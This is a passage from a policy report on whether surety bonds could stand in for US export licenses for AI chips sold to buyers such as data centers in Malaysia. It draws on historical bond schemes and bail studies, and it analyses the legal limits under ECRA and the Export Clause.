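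which is small beside a military budget. To such a buyer the bond is an extra charge of $15,000 per chip. Raising the penal sum wouldn't help much, because the bond would become too expensive for ordinary companies long before it deterred a government.

BIS would have to keep a veto, because financial penalties can't be the main safeguard against a state-backed buyer, and forfeiting a bond doesn't bring back the chips. Within a few days, BIS could check the names on each bond against its classified reports on foreign companies, which no surety could read. It could also limit how many chips a buyer can get under bond before an official reviews the buyer more closely. Underwriting would still hinder a state-backed buyer, which would lose a convincing front company each time it forfeited a bond.

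#### Sureties that contest claims

A surety facing a $62.5 million claim has a strong incentive to hire lawyers and delay payment. At a 10% annual discount rate, a three-year delay reduces the cost of the claim to about $47 million in today's money. With an 80% chance of payment, the expected cost is $37.6 million, less than the $50 million gain. To make up for the delay, the bond would have to be about $83 million.

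The contract could require the surety to pay a claim before disputing it, as a bank does under a standby letter of credit. BIS would present a few documents, such as the inspector's report and a record of the company's failure to produce the chips, and the surety would have 30 days to pay. If the surety later proved BIS wrong, it would get the money back with interest. BIS could also refuse new bonds from a surety that hadn't paid. This puts a lot of trust in BIS, so the documents would need to come from an inspector that neither side controlled.

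It is also unclear whether firms that sell protection reduce risk or just charge for it. LawAI reports that Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect liability insurers to do little to make AI companies safer through their prices. LawAI's author is more hopeful but agrees that many conditions would have to be met. A chip surety's task is easier in one way, because it has to find out whether 3,333 boxes are in a building, while an insurer would have to judge whether an AI model might cause a disaster. But the surety will pay for inspections only while they save it more in claims than they cost. If BIS rarely made claims, the surety could stop inspecting and keep the premiums.

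#### Many claims at once

A surety can survive one bad buyer, but a very large buyer could leave it with a very large claim. If all of the roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed had carried bonds at $18,750 each, and Megaspeed couldn't account for any of them, the claim would have come to about $940 million. Several sureties could also face losses at the same time if a flaw in the location software let smugglers fake replies all over the world, or if a host government ordered every data center in the country to shut out American inspectors.

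Losses like these are hard to price. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers lack data on the frequency and size of AI losses, which they need for any pricing. A surety for chips would have much the same problem, since even the total amount of smuggling is very uncertain.

A federal backstop wouldn't make much sense for chip export sureties. CSIS suggests preparing one for catastrophic AI losses that hit many insurers at once, like the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents. But chip sureties owe their money to the US government, so the government would be guaranteeing a payment to itself, and the sureties would have less reason to be careful. It would be better to cap how much any surety can guarantee for one buyer or country and make it share larger bonds with others. That would slow the largest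 orders, which probably deserve a closer look anyway.

#### Buyers that no surety will cover

A start-up in Johor with two customers and no accounts looks risky to a surety for the same reasons it looks risky to BIS. The surety might ask for full collateral, or refuse because investigating the company would cost more than the premium. Sureties might also avoid entire countries where courts make it hard to recover money.

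Buyers that couldn't get a bond would still need the option of an ordinary license. They might get one sooner if the companies with bonds left the queue and BIS kept its staff. But officials could start to treat the lack of a bond as a warning sign, and then a surety's commercial decision would in effect become a denial that the buyer couldn't appeal. BIS could reduce that risk by telling its reviewers to ignore whether an applicant had sought a bond, although knowing about it might still influence them.

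A bond would save little on a small order, even when the buyer is sound. A 76-day delay on 100 H200s worth $3 million costs about $250,000. If underwriting and inspections cost the surety $200,000 regardless of the order's size, a bond would save the buyer at most $50,000.

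## What happened when bonds and private guarantors were used elsewhere?

Governments have used bonds and private guarantors for more than two centuries to control goods and people they couldn't watch themselves. Some of these schemes tried to keep goods out of a forbidden market or an enemy's hands, much as a chip bond would, but little good data on their results survives. The best measurements come from less similar cases, involving defendants on bail and oil producers in Texas.

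### Ships under the Embargo Act

In December 1807 Congress forbade American ships to sail for foreign ports. President Jefferson hoped that losing American trade would make Britain and France stop seizing neutral ships. Trade between American ports stayed legal, so a captain could leave Boston with flour for Savannah and sail to Jamaica instead.

Congress tried to prevent this with bonds. Under the Embargo Act, a seagoing merchant ship with cargo couldn't leave one American port for another until its owner or master, with at least one surety, signed a bond for double the value of the ship and cargo. The signers promised to land the goods in the United States, "dangers of the seas excepted". In January 1808 Congress extended the requirement to smaller coasting vessels. A certificate from the customs collector at the port of arrival showed that the goods had landed, so a missing certificate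 was evidence of a breach.

The exception for dangers of the seas was the weak point. Captains turned up in the West Indies or Nova Scotia and claimed that a storm had driven them there, and usually only the crew could contradict them. Suppose a ship and its cargo were worth $15,000, so that the bond was $30,000. If courts accepted the storm story nine times in ten, the bond cost a dishonest owner

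0.10 × $30,000 = $3,000

on average. Smuggling paid if the cargo sold for over $3,000 more abroad than at home. In January 1809 Congress raised the bond to six times the value and restricted the excuses an owner could plead. The higher bond alone would have raised the average cost to $9,000.

Until 1809 the bonds applied only to ships, so they did not cover much of the smuggling. Farmers and traders took goods into Canada by sled, wagon and raft. Hao Global got around export licensing in a similar way, by buying its chips inside the United States.

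The sureties were private individuals, often merchants, rather than firms with inspectors. In New England ports, where the embargo was ruining trade, a surety might well have wanted the captain to evade the embargo.

Recorded American exports fell from about $108 million in 1807 to $22 million in 1808. The embargo clearly stopped a lot of trade, but the figures leave out smuggling and don't separate the effect of the bonds from that of the ban itself and the naval patrols. It is unclear how many bonds the government collected on. Congress evidently didn't think the bonds were enough. In April 1808, within four months of turning to them, it went back to relying on officials' judgment as well, by letting customs collectors detain any ship they suspected of planning to evade the law. Congress repealed the embargo in March 1809.

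These bonds are the closest case to a chip bond in legal form, because the sureties owed the government money if portable goods went to the wrong country. But a chip in a data center can respond to a timed request every day, whereas nobody could check on a ship at sea.

### The Netherlands Overseas Trust

In the First World War, Britain wanted to keep food and raw materials from Germany, but the neutral Netherlands imported the same goods for its own use and could send them up the Rhine to Germany. A ship's papers didn't reliably show where its cargo would end up. *Neutrality in the balance* (Kruizinga, 2005) reports that Britain had detained 52 ships by August 30, 1914, less than four weeks after it entered the war. Britain eventually released most of them, but proving that a cargo was for Dutch use took so long that the delays hurt Dutch industry. Britain had reason to be suspicious, because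 German companies had set up dummy firms in neutral countries to pass goods on.

The Dutch government agreed to guarantee some goods consigned to it, starting with grain. It refused to guarantee everything, because a treaty required it to leave trade on the Rhine free and it feared German retaliation. Dutch businessmen offered the guarantee instead. They founded the Netherlands Overseas Trust on November 24, 1914, according to *Netherlands Overseas Trust (NOT)* (2014), an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

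Anyone importing overseas goods on the Allies' contraband lists had to sign a contract with the Trust and pay a sizable deposit. Hansard (1916), the record of British parliamentary debates, lists the main terms. The importer had to deposit securities or provide a bank guarantee, and use a shipping company that had accepted the Trust's conditions. The goods, and anything made from them, had to stay in the Netherlands unless the Trust authorized their export. The importer also needed a direct interest in the goods and couldn't be a forwarding agent. This requirement would have excluded Company-1 in the Super Micro case, if prosecutors are right about the company.

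For goods leaving Britain, the guarantee worked alongside export licenses. A minister explained in Hansard (1915) that the War Trade Department issued a license when the exporter showed the Trust's written consent to receive the goods. The Trust guaranteed that the goods wouldn't reach a country at war, and the British exporter was not responsible for them after that. British officials therefore still licensed each sale but left most of the checking of the buyer to the Trust.

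Goods from elsewhere could pass through the blockade if the ship stopped at a British port for inspection. Unlike BIS, Britain could also cut off the whole country's overseas trade, including that of the businessmen who ran the Trust, so they had a strong reason to police their fellow importers. An importer the Trust rejected couldn't go to a more lenient competitor. Chip sureties would compete for customers, which should lower premiums but could also lower standards.

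In return, the Trust's founders persuaded the Allies to exempt several Dutch East Indies luxury goods, which Dutch companies then sold to Germany at great profit. The Trust's chairman, Cornelis van Aalst, ran a company that shipped coffee and tobacco from the Indies. A member of Parliament complained that another member of the Trust owned a newspaper that had attacked the British Empire (Hansard, 1918). Guarantors with their own trading interests may know the business well, but the Trust bargained with the government it was supposed to protect.

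1914-1918-online describes excellent relations between the Trust and Britain in 1915 and 1916, and the Trust inspired a similar body in Switzerland. *Nelson's history of the war*, a wartime account, mentions agreements with merchants in Sweden, Norway and Denmark too. This shows that Britain found the arrangement useful, but not how much still reached Germany. A guarantee on particular goods also can't prevent substitution. A Dutch family that ate imported grain could sell its own potatoes to Germany. Similarly, a cloud company could use bonded chips for its Malaysian customers and rent its older ones to Chinese companies.

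Relations worsened in 1917 and 1918, when German submarines made the stop at a British port nearly impossible. The Trust closed after the peace treaty.

### Trucks under the TIR system

A truck driving from Turkey to Germany crosses several countries, and each loses tax revenue if the driver secretly sells the load there. Each country could open the truck at the border and demand its own guarantee. Under the TIR system (the initials stand for "international road transport" in French), the driver carries a booklet called a carnet, which serves as a customs declaration and proof of a guarantee in every country on the route. UNECE's *TIR Handbook* (2018), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, describes the procedure:

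1. Customs officers at the start check the goods, seal the truck and keep a page of the carnet.
2. When the truck leaves the country, officers at the border check the seal, remove another page and send it to the first office, which compares the two.
3. Officers in the other countries on the route do the same, normally without opening the truck.
4. If a page doesn't come back or something looks wrong, customs investigates and demands any duty from the trucking company.
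5. If the company can't pay, customs can claim from the national truckers' association, up to a fixed limit. The association recovers its money through an international chain of guarantors, which large insurers support.

#### How the guarantee failed

In the 1990s smugglers exploited the slow paperwork in this system and in the European Union's own transit system. A senior EU official quoted by European Sources Online said the paper procedure took so long that trucks had time to disappear with their loads. According to the Brussels newspaper European Voice, the tax and duty evaded on a container could reach 500,000 ecu (the currency unit that preceded the euro) for spirits and 1 million ecu for cigarettes, or roughly $1.15 million at early 1997 exchange rates.

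The guarantee was far smaller. European Court of Auditors' *Special Report No 8/99* (2000) puts it at a maximum of $50,000 for each TIR carnet. On a container of cigarettes that was about

$50,000 ÷ $1,150,000 = 4%

of the possible loss. Even a guarantor that always paid immediately would have left the government with nearly all of it.

The insurers refused to honor their policies because the debts from trade between the EU and central and eastern Europe were so large. Most of these debts arose in a single EU country. The insurers ended their contract at the end of 1994. By October 1998 more than 5,000 claims were still unpaid, according to UNECE's *Report of the Working Party on Customs Questions Affecting Transport* (1998), and the dispute threatened the survival of some national associations. *Application of the TIR Convention* (2004), from the International Road Transport Union (IRU),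 which runs the guarantee chain, dates the arbitration decision to December 16, 2003, almost nine years after the insurers left.

Requiring sureties to pay first and dispute later would address this kind of delay. It wouldn't help if the surety couldn't afford the claims, and in the TIR case losses from one region came in all at once. Chip losses could be just as concentrated if several sureties covered data centers in the same country.

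#### How customs lost its claims

Governments also failed to use guarantees they had. In the EU's own transit system, a guarantor owed nothing if customs didn't warn it within 12 months. The European Court of Auditors found ten cases, worth about 200,000 ecu, in which customs had missed that deadline. In another case, which involved four countries, customs had collected only 15% of a debt of about 646,000 ecu. The auditors blamed apparent delays in passing on demands, too small a guarantee or the wrong guarantor's name. BIS has trouble keeping up with license applications, so it could easily miss such deadlines too.

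Some guarantees covered too many loads at once. A regular user of the EU system could get several copies of one guarantee certificate and use each up to the full limit. In one case, the duties demanded on smuggled cigarettes came to about 2.8 million ecu, but the guarantee was for about 200,000 ecu and earlier claims had already used it up. Chip bonds would need a register that links each chip's serial number to one bond. Otherwise, a company could use the same $62.5 million to back several orders.

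European Voice reported that Spanish customs officers claimed to check every consignment of sensitive goods but spent only ten minutes on each, while Dutch officers checked 1% and spent up to 12 hours on each. An investigator said ten minutes wasn't long enough to open the truck. The Dutch approach is probably better for counting servers, provided the consignments are chosen at random, because a quick look wouldn't have exposed the replicas in the Super Micro case.

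#### How the system recovered

In August 1995, the road transport union hired a surveillance company to check that customs had properly closed each carnet, according to Commercial Motor's *Carnet system under attack*. From 1999, truckers could use the system only if they had sound finances and no record of serious or repeated customs offenses. From 2006, destination customs offices confirmed electronically that each journey had ended.

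The guarantee also grew, though more slowly. The EU set it at €60,000 in 2003, and the guarantee chain raised its maximum to €100,000 in 2016, which would still fall far short of the tax on a load of cigarettes. In UNECE's *Report of the Working Party on Customs Questions Affecting Transport* (2003), the head of a committee that had reviewed the system concluded that better controls were the best way to fight fraud. The system went through another crisis in 2002, but by 2018 it operated in 60 countries. Private guarantors could cover this trade once dishonest companies had more trouble getting a carnet and customs found out sooner when a truck had gone missing.

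#### Ordinary customs bonds

American importers use simpler guarantees. To get goods before US Customs and Border Protection has finished checking the entry, an importer files a bond with the agency, in which a surety promises to pay any duties the importer fails to pay. Regular importers usually buy a continuous bond equal to 10% of the duties, taxes and fees they paid over the past year, with a minimum of $50,000.

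The same bond covers goods that customs releases conditionally. If the importer doesn't return them when customs orders it to, the importer and the surety can owe the full value of the goods, or three times that value if the goods are restricted. This is a fixed penalty for failing to produce something, like the one proposed for missing chips. But American courts normally have jurisdiction over the importer and the surety, and customs makes the demand soon after the goods arrive, whereas a chip bond would have to last for years.

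### Defendants on bail

Bail provides the best evidence of what a commercial surety adds. A court releases a defendant before trial, and a bond dealer promises to pay the court if the defendant doesn't return. The defendant pays the dealer a nonrefundable fee. Critics, including a Supreme Court justice, argued that the defendant therefore had no financial reason to come back.

Helland and Tabarrok (2004), in *The Fugitive*, studied about 36,000 felony defendants whom courts released between 1988 and 1996. The data came from about 40 jurisdictions, which the Justice Department chose to represent the 75 most populous US counties. Some defendants only promised to return. Some paid the court a deposit of up to 10% of their bail and owed the rest if they fled. Others paid the full bail in cash or used a bond dealer.

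The table gives the raw figures. Its last column, the product of the other two, is the share of all released defendants who fled and were still missing a year later.

| Type of release | Missed court | Of those, still missing after a year | Fugitives among all released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 26% | 32% | 8% |
| Deposit of up to 10% | 21% | 33% | 7% |
| Full cash payment | 20% | 40% | 8% |
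| Commercial surety | 17% | 21% | 4% |

Judges tend to set stricter terms for more serious charges, so these groups differ in more than their type of release. To account for this, Helland and Tabarrok used each defendant's charge, record, age, sex, county and other details to estimate how likely each type of release was. They then paired defendants who were about equally likely to receive a given type of release but had received different types.

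In these pairs, defendants with a commercial surety were 7.3 percentage points (28%) less likely to miss court than those who had only promised to return, and 3.9 points (18%) less likely than those who had paid a deposit. There was no statistically significant difference between defendants with a commercial surety and those who had paid in full.

The surety made a much larger difference after a defendant fled. Defendants with a surety were 53% less likely to stay missing for a year than those who had only promised to return, and 64% less likely than those who had paid in cash.

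#### Why the results are credible, and where they aren't

Bond dealers can reject clients who seem likely to flee, which could explain part of the result. The study offers some evidence against this. If dealers were simply choosing more law-abiding people, their clients should have been arrested for new crimes less often, but they were arrested about as often as matched defendants released on promises or deposits.

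Another test followed defendants who were arrested again while free on a promise to appear in court. Of the 191 whom courts released on a promise again, about 8% became fugitives in the first case. Of the 134 who needed a surety the second time, two people (1.5%) did. Bond dealers hadn't selected any of these defendants for the first release, but the groups are small, and judges didn't choose at random whom to require a surety from in the second case.

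Some doubt remains because the data don't record things like a defendant's savings or family, which a bond dealer learns a lot about from the application form. Dealers may therefore be choosing more reliable defendants rather than improving their behavior. This kind of screening would be an advantage in a chip surety, since rejecting bad buyers is part of its job.

#### What the bail results suggest for chips

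Bail bond dealers ask relatives to cosign the bond, remind defendants of court dates and sometimes make them check in. If a defendant disappears, the dealer typically has 90 to 180 days to find him before losing the money. The police can spend less time searching for each defendant, and Baltimore alone had 54,000 unserved arrest warrants in 1999. BIS has a similar shortage of people to check on buyers abroad.

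The most useful comparison for designing a chip bond is between defendants who had a surety and those who put up the full bail themselves in cash. The two groups appeared in court about equally reliably. By analogy, a surety might prevent no more diversions than a full cash deposit would. The reasons to use a surety would then be that honest companies wouldn't have to deposit the full amount and that the surety would search for missing chips.

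The recapture results probably won't carry over to chip exports. Bounty hunters working for a bail bond dealer can enter a fugitive's home without a warrant and take him across state lines. A chip surety would have only the rights in its contract, and it couldn't seize servers in Shenzhen.

Giving a private company such powers would also be undesirable. Hammill (2022) describes a 2017 case in Montana, which didn't regulate bounty hunting. Five members of a paramilitary group kicked in a man's door at night and seized him at gunpoint in front of his wife and young daughter.

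Bond dealers may also judge risk better than officials do. Helland and Tabarrok mention a study of New Haven in 1990, where judges set higher bail for minority defendants than for white ones, while dealers charged the minority defendants lower rates. The likely explanation is that judges had overestimated the minority defendants' risk of flight, and competition made the dealers correct for it. A company in Johor that BIS distrusts mainly because of its location might benefit in the same way if several sureties competed for its business.

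### Oil producers in Texas

An oil company with few assets can pollute groundwater or abandon a well, go bankrupt and leave the cleanup to taxpayers. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it is also why fines don't deter shell companies that smuggle chips.

A 2001 Texas law required producers to buy private cover for damage beyond what they could pay for themselves. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers based the price on each company's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. Careless companies with few assets therefore paid more.

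Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used administrative data from Texas to measure the effects. The rule took effect for each company when its operating license came up for renewal, so he could compare companies already covered with those still waiting. Small companies' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, while some high-cost production stopped.

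An earlier working-paper version of the study reported that about 6% of producers left the market immediately. Most of these were small, and they were more likely than other producers to have poor environmental records. Among the companies that stayed, the smallest 80% cut oil production by about 4% on average, and the largest 20% didn't change theirs.

This result is encouraging for chip bonds, because the requirement mainly affected the companies it was aimed at. A company that could pay for the damage it caused had little reason to change. But some of the small producers that left may have been careful and simply unable to afford the cover, just as an honest start-up in Johor might fail to get a chip bond. The study also looked at only one state and one industry, and leaking wells, unlike chips, can't be moved before an inspector arrives.

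The law didn't solve the whole problem, partly because the bonds were small. Texas bases the amount on the number of wells, and for many years $250,000 was enough for any company with 100 wells or more. For a company with 1,000 wells, that comes to

$250,000 ÷ 1,000 = $250 per well,

while plugging a well commonly costs tens of thousands of dollars. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies went bankrupt in Texas in a single year during the pandemic. An advocacy group expected taxpayers to pay for plugging many of the wells they abandoned. So a bond can drive out the worst small companies and still be far too small for the failure of a large one.

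### When guarantors worked

The successful guarantors could detect breaches without relying on the word of the person they guaranteed. A court knows within minutes that a defendant hasn't appeared, and an abandoned well is hard to hide. A chip that stops responding is also a fairly clear signal. Remote use is harder to observe because a surety would have to trust the data center's own customer records, as a customs officer had to trust a captain's account of a storm. It would be safer for sureties to guarantee chips' locations first and add remote use once auditors have tested ways to measure it.

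They could also estimate their losses. Bond dealers deal with many similar defendants, and they report that they need 95% of their clients to appear in court just to break even. A chip surety that charged 2% a year, recovered nothing from dishonest buyers and faced an 80% chance of paying for each diversion would break even on one year's premium if

0.02 ÷ 0.80 = 2.5%

of its buyers diverted their chips that year, before it paid for any inspections. That leaves little room for error when estimates of total smuggling vary so widely. The TIR insurers had decades of experience, and trade with eastern Europe still produced more claims than they were willing to pay. Sureties would probably have to start with small limits and high premiums, and lower the price as they learned how often buyers cheat.

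A guarantor's refusal had consequences because a government enforced it. An importer without the Trust's approval risked losing the cargo to the British navy, and a Texas producer without cover couldn't renew its license. A chip surety would have the same power if BIS stopped bonded shipments to any company that lost its cover. Losing cover would matter a great deal to a data center company that needs new chips every year, but hardly at all to a smuggler who plans to use a shell company once.

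## Would US law allow sureties in place of licenses?

BIS could probably make a bond a condition of a chip license today, and write a rule that lets bonded buyers skip the license. Letting a surety decide on its own who gets chips would require an act of Congress, and might be unconstitutional even then. These are predictions, because no court seems to have ruled on a bond of this kind.

| Scheme | How it would work for a Malaysian buyer | What it would take |
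|---|---|---|
| Bond as a license condition | BIS approves the sale, but the seller can't ship until the buyer's bond is on file | A BIS decision on each license |
| Bond for faster review | BIS takes bonded applications first | A BIS policy, plus an executive order to cut the other departments' time |
| Bond for a license exception | The seller ships once BIS has the bond and has checked the names | A new BIS rule |
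| Bond in place of government review | The surety alone decides whether the buyer qualifies | An act of Congress |

### What BIS can do under current law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Secretary attach license conditions that bind both Americans and foreigners, according to the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* and the sections that follow it. The Secretary can also require "measures for compliance" and take other necessary steps that the law doesn't prohibit.

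BIS would probably win a legal challenge if it required bonds as a condition of export licenses, though this is less certain than before 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. BIS already uses license conditions to ban resale and require inspections, and requiring money to back such promises wouldn't be a large change. However, ECRA's licensing sections don't mention bonds, whereas US customs law expressly lets officials demand them. An opponent could argue that Congress would have included similar language in ECRA if it had wanted BIS to require bonds.

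ECRA also allows exceptions to licensing requirements, "as warranted", to further the law's objectives. BIS could create one without asking for public comments, because the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section and the one after it exempt most export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules. The President would only have to notify two committees of Congress in advance and explain the change. The exception couldn't cover militarily significant exports to countries that the Secretary of State has found to repeatedly support terrorism, because ECRA requires a license for those exports.

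Faster review is partly up to BIS, which controls the order of its own work. But Executive Order 12981 gives the other departments 30 days to review an application, and only the President can change that. Congress wrote in ECRA that BIS should generally decide within 30 days, but only as a nonbinding "sense of Congress".

### Why a surety can't replace the reviewers

Under ECRA, the President must rely on the heads of federal agencies to run export controls, and those agencies must take part in licensing decisions. They must also refuse a license if the export would seriously harm the US defense industrial base. When BIS writes an exception, it can judge that risk for a whole class of shipments. A surety has no way to judge it, since its business is assessing whether a buyer will cost it money.

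Congress could change the statute, but the Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised law under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions.

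It is therefore fairly well settled that private firms may advise, test and administer as long as a government body has the final say. A license exception for bonded buyers could meet that standard if BIS wrote the criteria, could block any shipment, and kept the ordinary license open to everyone else, so that a company that couldn't get a bond could still ask the government for permission.

The law is less clear on how much a surety may decide. BIS already relies on private laboratories to test chips bound for China, but a laboratory only measures a chip against limits that BIS has set. A surety would use its own judgment, and might turn down a sound company because it distrusts the courts in that company's country. If applications without bonds then sat at BIS for a year, a judge might conclude that the sureties were in practice deciding who gets chips.

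### The ban on fees

ECRA bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for a license or other authorization. BIS can't charge applicants for its own work, so it couldn't bill them for checking the names on a bond or take part of the premium to hire more staff. Congress has allowed such charges elsewhere. The Arms Export Control Act, for example, requires arms brokers to register with the government and pay a fee (U.S. Code 2012).

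It is unclear whether the ban covers a premium paid to a private surety. No court appeared to have interpreted the ban by March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). BIS could argue that it charges nothing itself, and that exporters already pay lawyers and testing laboratories to get a license. An opponent could answer that the ban doesn't specify who must do the charging, and that "in connection with" is a broad phrase.

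The opponent's case is strongest if a bond buys faster review, because the buyer is then paying for quicker "processing". It is weaker for a license exception, because the exporter doesn't apply for a license. But the ban also covers any "other request" under the export rules, and asking BIS to check names might count as one.

### The ban on taxing exports

The Constitution's Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported ..." The framers included it to reassure southern states, which feared that northern states would use Congress to tax their exports. Congress can't repeal this clause by passing a law, as it could with ECRA's fee ban.

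#### What the Supreme Court has decided

Two modern cases set most of the rules on taxing exports. In one, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996), IBM had shipped products to its foreign subsidiaries and insured some of the shipments with foreign companies, and the government taxed the premiums. The Court struck down the tax for export shipments, even though it also applied to insurance unrelated to exports. It left standing a 1915 decision that had treated insurance for the voyage as necessary for exporting. By the same reasoning, Congress probably couldn't tax the premium on a bond that a chip exporter needs in order to ship.

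Two years later, in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), the government defended a charge of 0.125% of the value of cargo passing through American ports as a fee for using the harbors. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument for exports. A ship's use of a harbor depends on things like its size and length of stay, so a charge based only on the cargo's value didn't match the service.

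The Court contrasted the harbor charge with one it had upheld in *Pace v. Burgess* (1876). Tobacco for export was exempt from a domestic tax, but each package had to carry a 25-cent stamp to prevent fraud. The price of the stamp didn't depend on the quantity or value of the tobacco in the package, and it wasn't excessive compared with the cost of running the exemption.

A bonded license exception would have much the same purpose as the tobacco stamp, since it would spare honest exporters a burden while guarding against cheats. The price is the problem. Suppose BIS sold the bonds itself and charged 2% a year on the $62.5 million bond in the earlier example. It would collect $1.25 million a year on a $100 million order, while the harbor charge on the same order would have been

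$100 million × 0.00125 = $125,000.

A government premium that was ten times as large and also based on value would almost certainly fail. A flat fee that covered the cost of checking each bond might pass under *Pace*, but ECRA's fee ban would still prohibit it.

#### Premiums paid to a private surety

A premium that a buyer pays to a private surety is probably not a tax, because the Treasury gets none of it and the surety sets the price according to its own risk. An opponent could quote the Court's old rule that judges should look at "things rather than names", and argue that a payment the government makes compulsory is a tax whoever receives it. That argument would be much stronger if sureties had to pass part of each premium to the government.

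#### Forfeited bonds

The Treasury collects on a bond only if the company breaks its promise about where it will keep the chips, and that breach happens in Malaysia, after the export from the United States is over. The Court has described the clause as covering charges on goods "by reason or because of their exportation", or while they are being exported. A payment for a later breach doesn't fit that description well.

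The legal argument is weaker if a company has to pay for chips it lost in a fire, so excusing confirmed losses would also make the scheme easier to defend in court.

A forfeited bond might also look like a disguised fine. BIS normally has to offer a company a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, but it could collect on a bond within 30 days. *Clark v. Barnard* (1883) supports collecting a fixed sum. The Supreme Court let Rhode Island collect a railroad's whole $100,000 bond without proving any loss, but a statute had required that bond. BIS would have a stronger legal case if Congress specifically authorized chip bonds and gave buyers a hearing after payment.

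#### Chips that ship from Taiwan

The Export Clause protects goods exported "from any State", but many Nvidia servers go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. Some court decisions suggest that the clause doesn't cover such shipments. The Supreme Court hasn't squarely decided the question, according to Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*. The fee ban isn't limited to goods exported from a state.

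### The dispute over chip revenue from China

The government's recent deals with Nvidia raise both questions more directly. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China. Former officials quickly pointed to the fee ban. One of them, a lawyer named Kendler, told Export Compliance Daily (*US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, 2025) that the authority for the deals was "murky" even if they were separate from licensing. Members of Congress argued in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025) that the fee ban and the Export Clause both prohibited the payment.

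For the H200, the administration used the 25% import tariff instead. It relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security.

Dong argues that the government only changed where it collects the money. Chips for American data centers, research, start-ups and most other domestic uses are exempt, so in practice the tariff falls on chips bound for China, which enter the United States only because BIS requires it. She concludes that the charge breaks the fee ban, raises revenue without Congress's permission, and probably violates the Export Clause.

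The Congressional Research Service also describes how the tariff could be defended. The tariff could in principle apply to some chips that stay in the country, and a company could avoid it by making its chips for China in the United States. Courts have accepted license fees and tariffs under Section 232 before. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that a law on economic emergencies doesn't authorize tariffs, but noted that Section 232 does authorize duties.

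In December 2026, Palmer reported in *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* that Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, had described closed-door testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. According to Meeks, Teter had objected to the H20 payment, and the President then designed the H200 charge to get around the Constitution. Meeks also said that the government had first asked for 50%. This is an opponent's summary of testimony that the public can't read, but if a transcript supports it, it will be much harder to believe that the H200 charge is an ordinary tariff.

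The critics seem to have the better argument about what the charge is for. Whether that makes it illegal remains undecided, partly because the companies that pay it have little reason to sue. If Nvidia won, the government could refuse the licenses. The Cato Institute's *Trump's Unconstitutional Export Tax* predicted that the H20 deal might go unchallenged for some time. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware, but they sought access to its records, not an end to the arrangement. Dong thinks that rival chipmakers, cloud companies, American chip buyers and even some states could sue.

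A bond is easier to defend under the fee ban than the 25% charge. On a $100 million order, the charge takes $25 million however well the buyer behaves, while the Treasury collects on a bond only if chips go missing. But if courts read the ban broadly enough to stop the charge, opponents of sureties would cite the same decision.

Because of ECRA's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, a company couldn't use that act to challenge a bond requirement as foolish policy. Dong argues that judges can still step in when an agency violates the Constitution or a clear and specific prohibition, such as the fee ban.

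### What BIS could tell a surety

A surety would like to know whether BIS has ever refused the buyer a license or opened an investigation. ECRA requires BIS to withhold this information from the public unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. The law provides for sharing it with Congress, the Government Accountability Office and other federal agencies, but has no similar provision for private firms.

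BIS could arguably claim that a confidential message to one surety isn't public disclosure, or the Secretary could arguably decide that informing approved sureties serves the national interest.

The surety could instead require the buyer and the exporter to hand over their own records. It should ask both, because a denial letter goes to the license applicant, usually the exporter, and the buyer may not have a copy. The surety still wouldn't see other exporters' failed applications to supply the same buyer. BIS could still block a name without giving a reason, though the surety would learn something from the refusal.

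Information that a surety sends to BIS would be confidential too, but Congress could obtain it. A committee can also publish confidential records if the full committee decides that withholding them is against the national interest. After the release of the China licensing records in November 2026, a data center company might hesitate to let its surety file a customer list with BIS.

### Collecting the money

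A company must be incorporated in the United States to appear on the Treasury's list of approved sureties. BIS could therefore sue the surety in an American court rather than pursue a company in Johor. A Malaysian insurer could still take on part of an American surety's risk.

Another federal law could undermine the scheme, because it lets anyone whom US law requires to give a surety bond deposit Treasury securities of equal value instead. A smuggler with $62.5 million could then avoid the underwriting, which is the main reason to involve a surety. BIS could argue that the law doesn't apply because the exception is voluntary, but it would be safer for Congress to rule out the substitution.

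After paying BIS, the surety would have to recover its money from the buyer. ECRA covers foreign companies' dealings in controlled chips, but Malaysian courts don't automatically enforce American judgments, and courts in most countries refuse to collect another government's fines. The surety has a better chance of collecting than BIS does because it is claiming a private debt under a contract. If the contract requires arbitration, the surety can use the New York Convention, a treaty on enforcing arbitration awards that the United States and Malaysia have both joined.

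The buyer could still argue that the debt is in effect an American penalty, and a Malaysian judge might agree. A careful surety would therefore hold much of its collateral in the United States, which would raise the cost for honest buyers.

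## How do the options compare on speed, enforcement and security?

Suppose a company opening its first data center in Johor orders 1,000 H200s for $30 million. Today it needs an individual license. In principle, the US government could instead approve it as a validated end user, let it use a license exception for chips that report their location, accept a surety bond, or combine a bond with location checks and a government veto.

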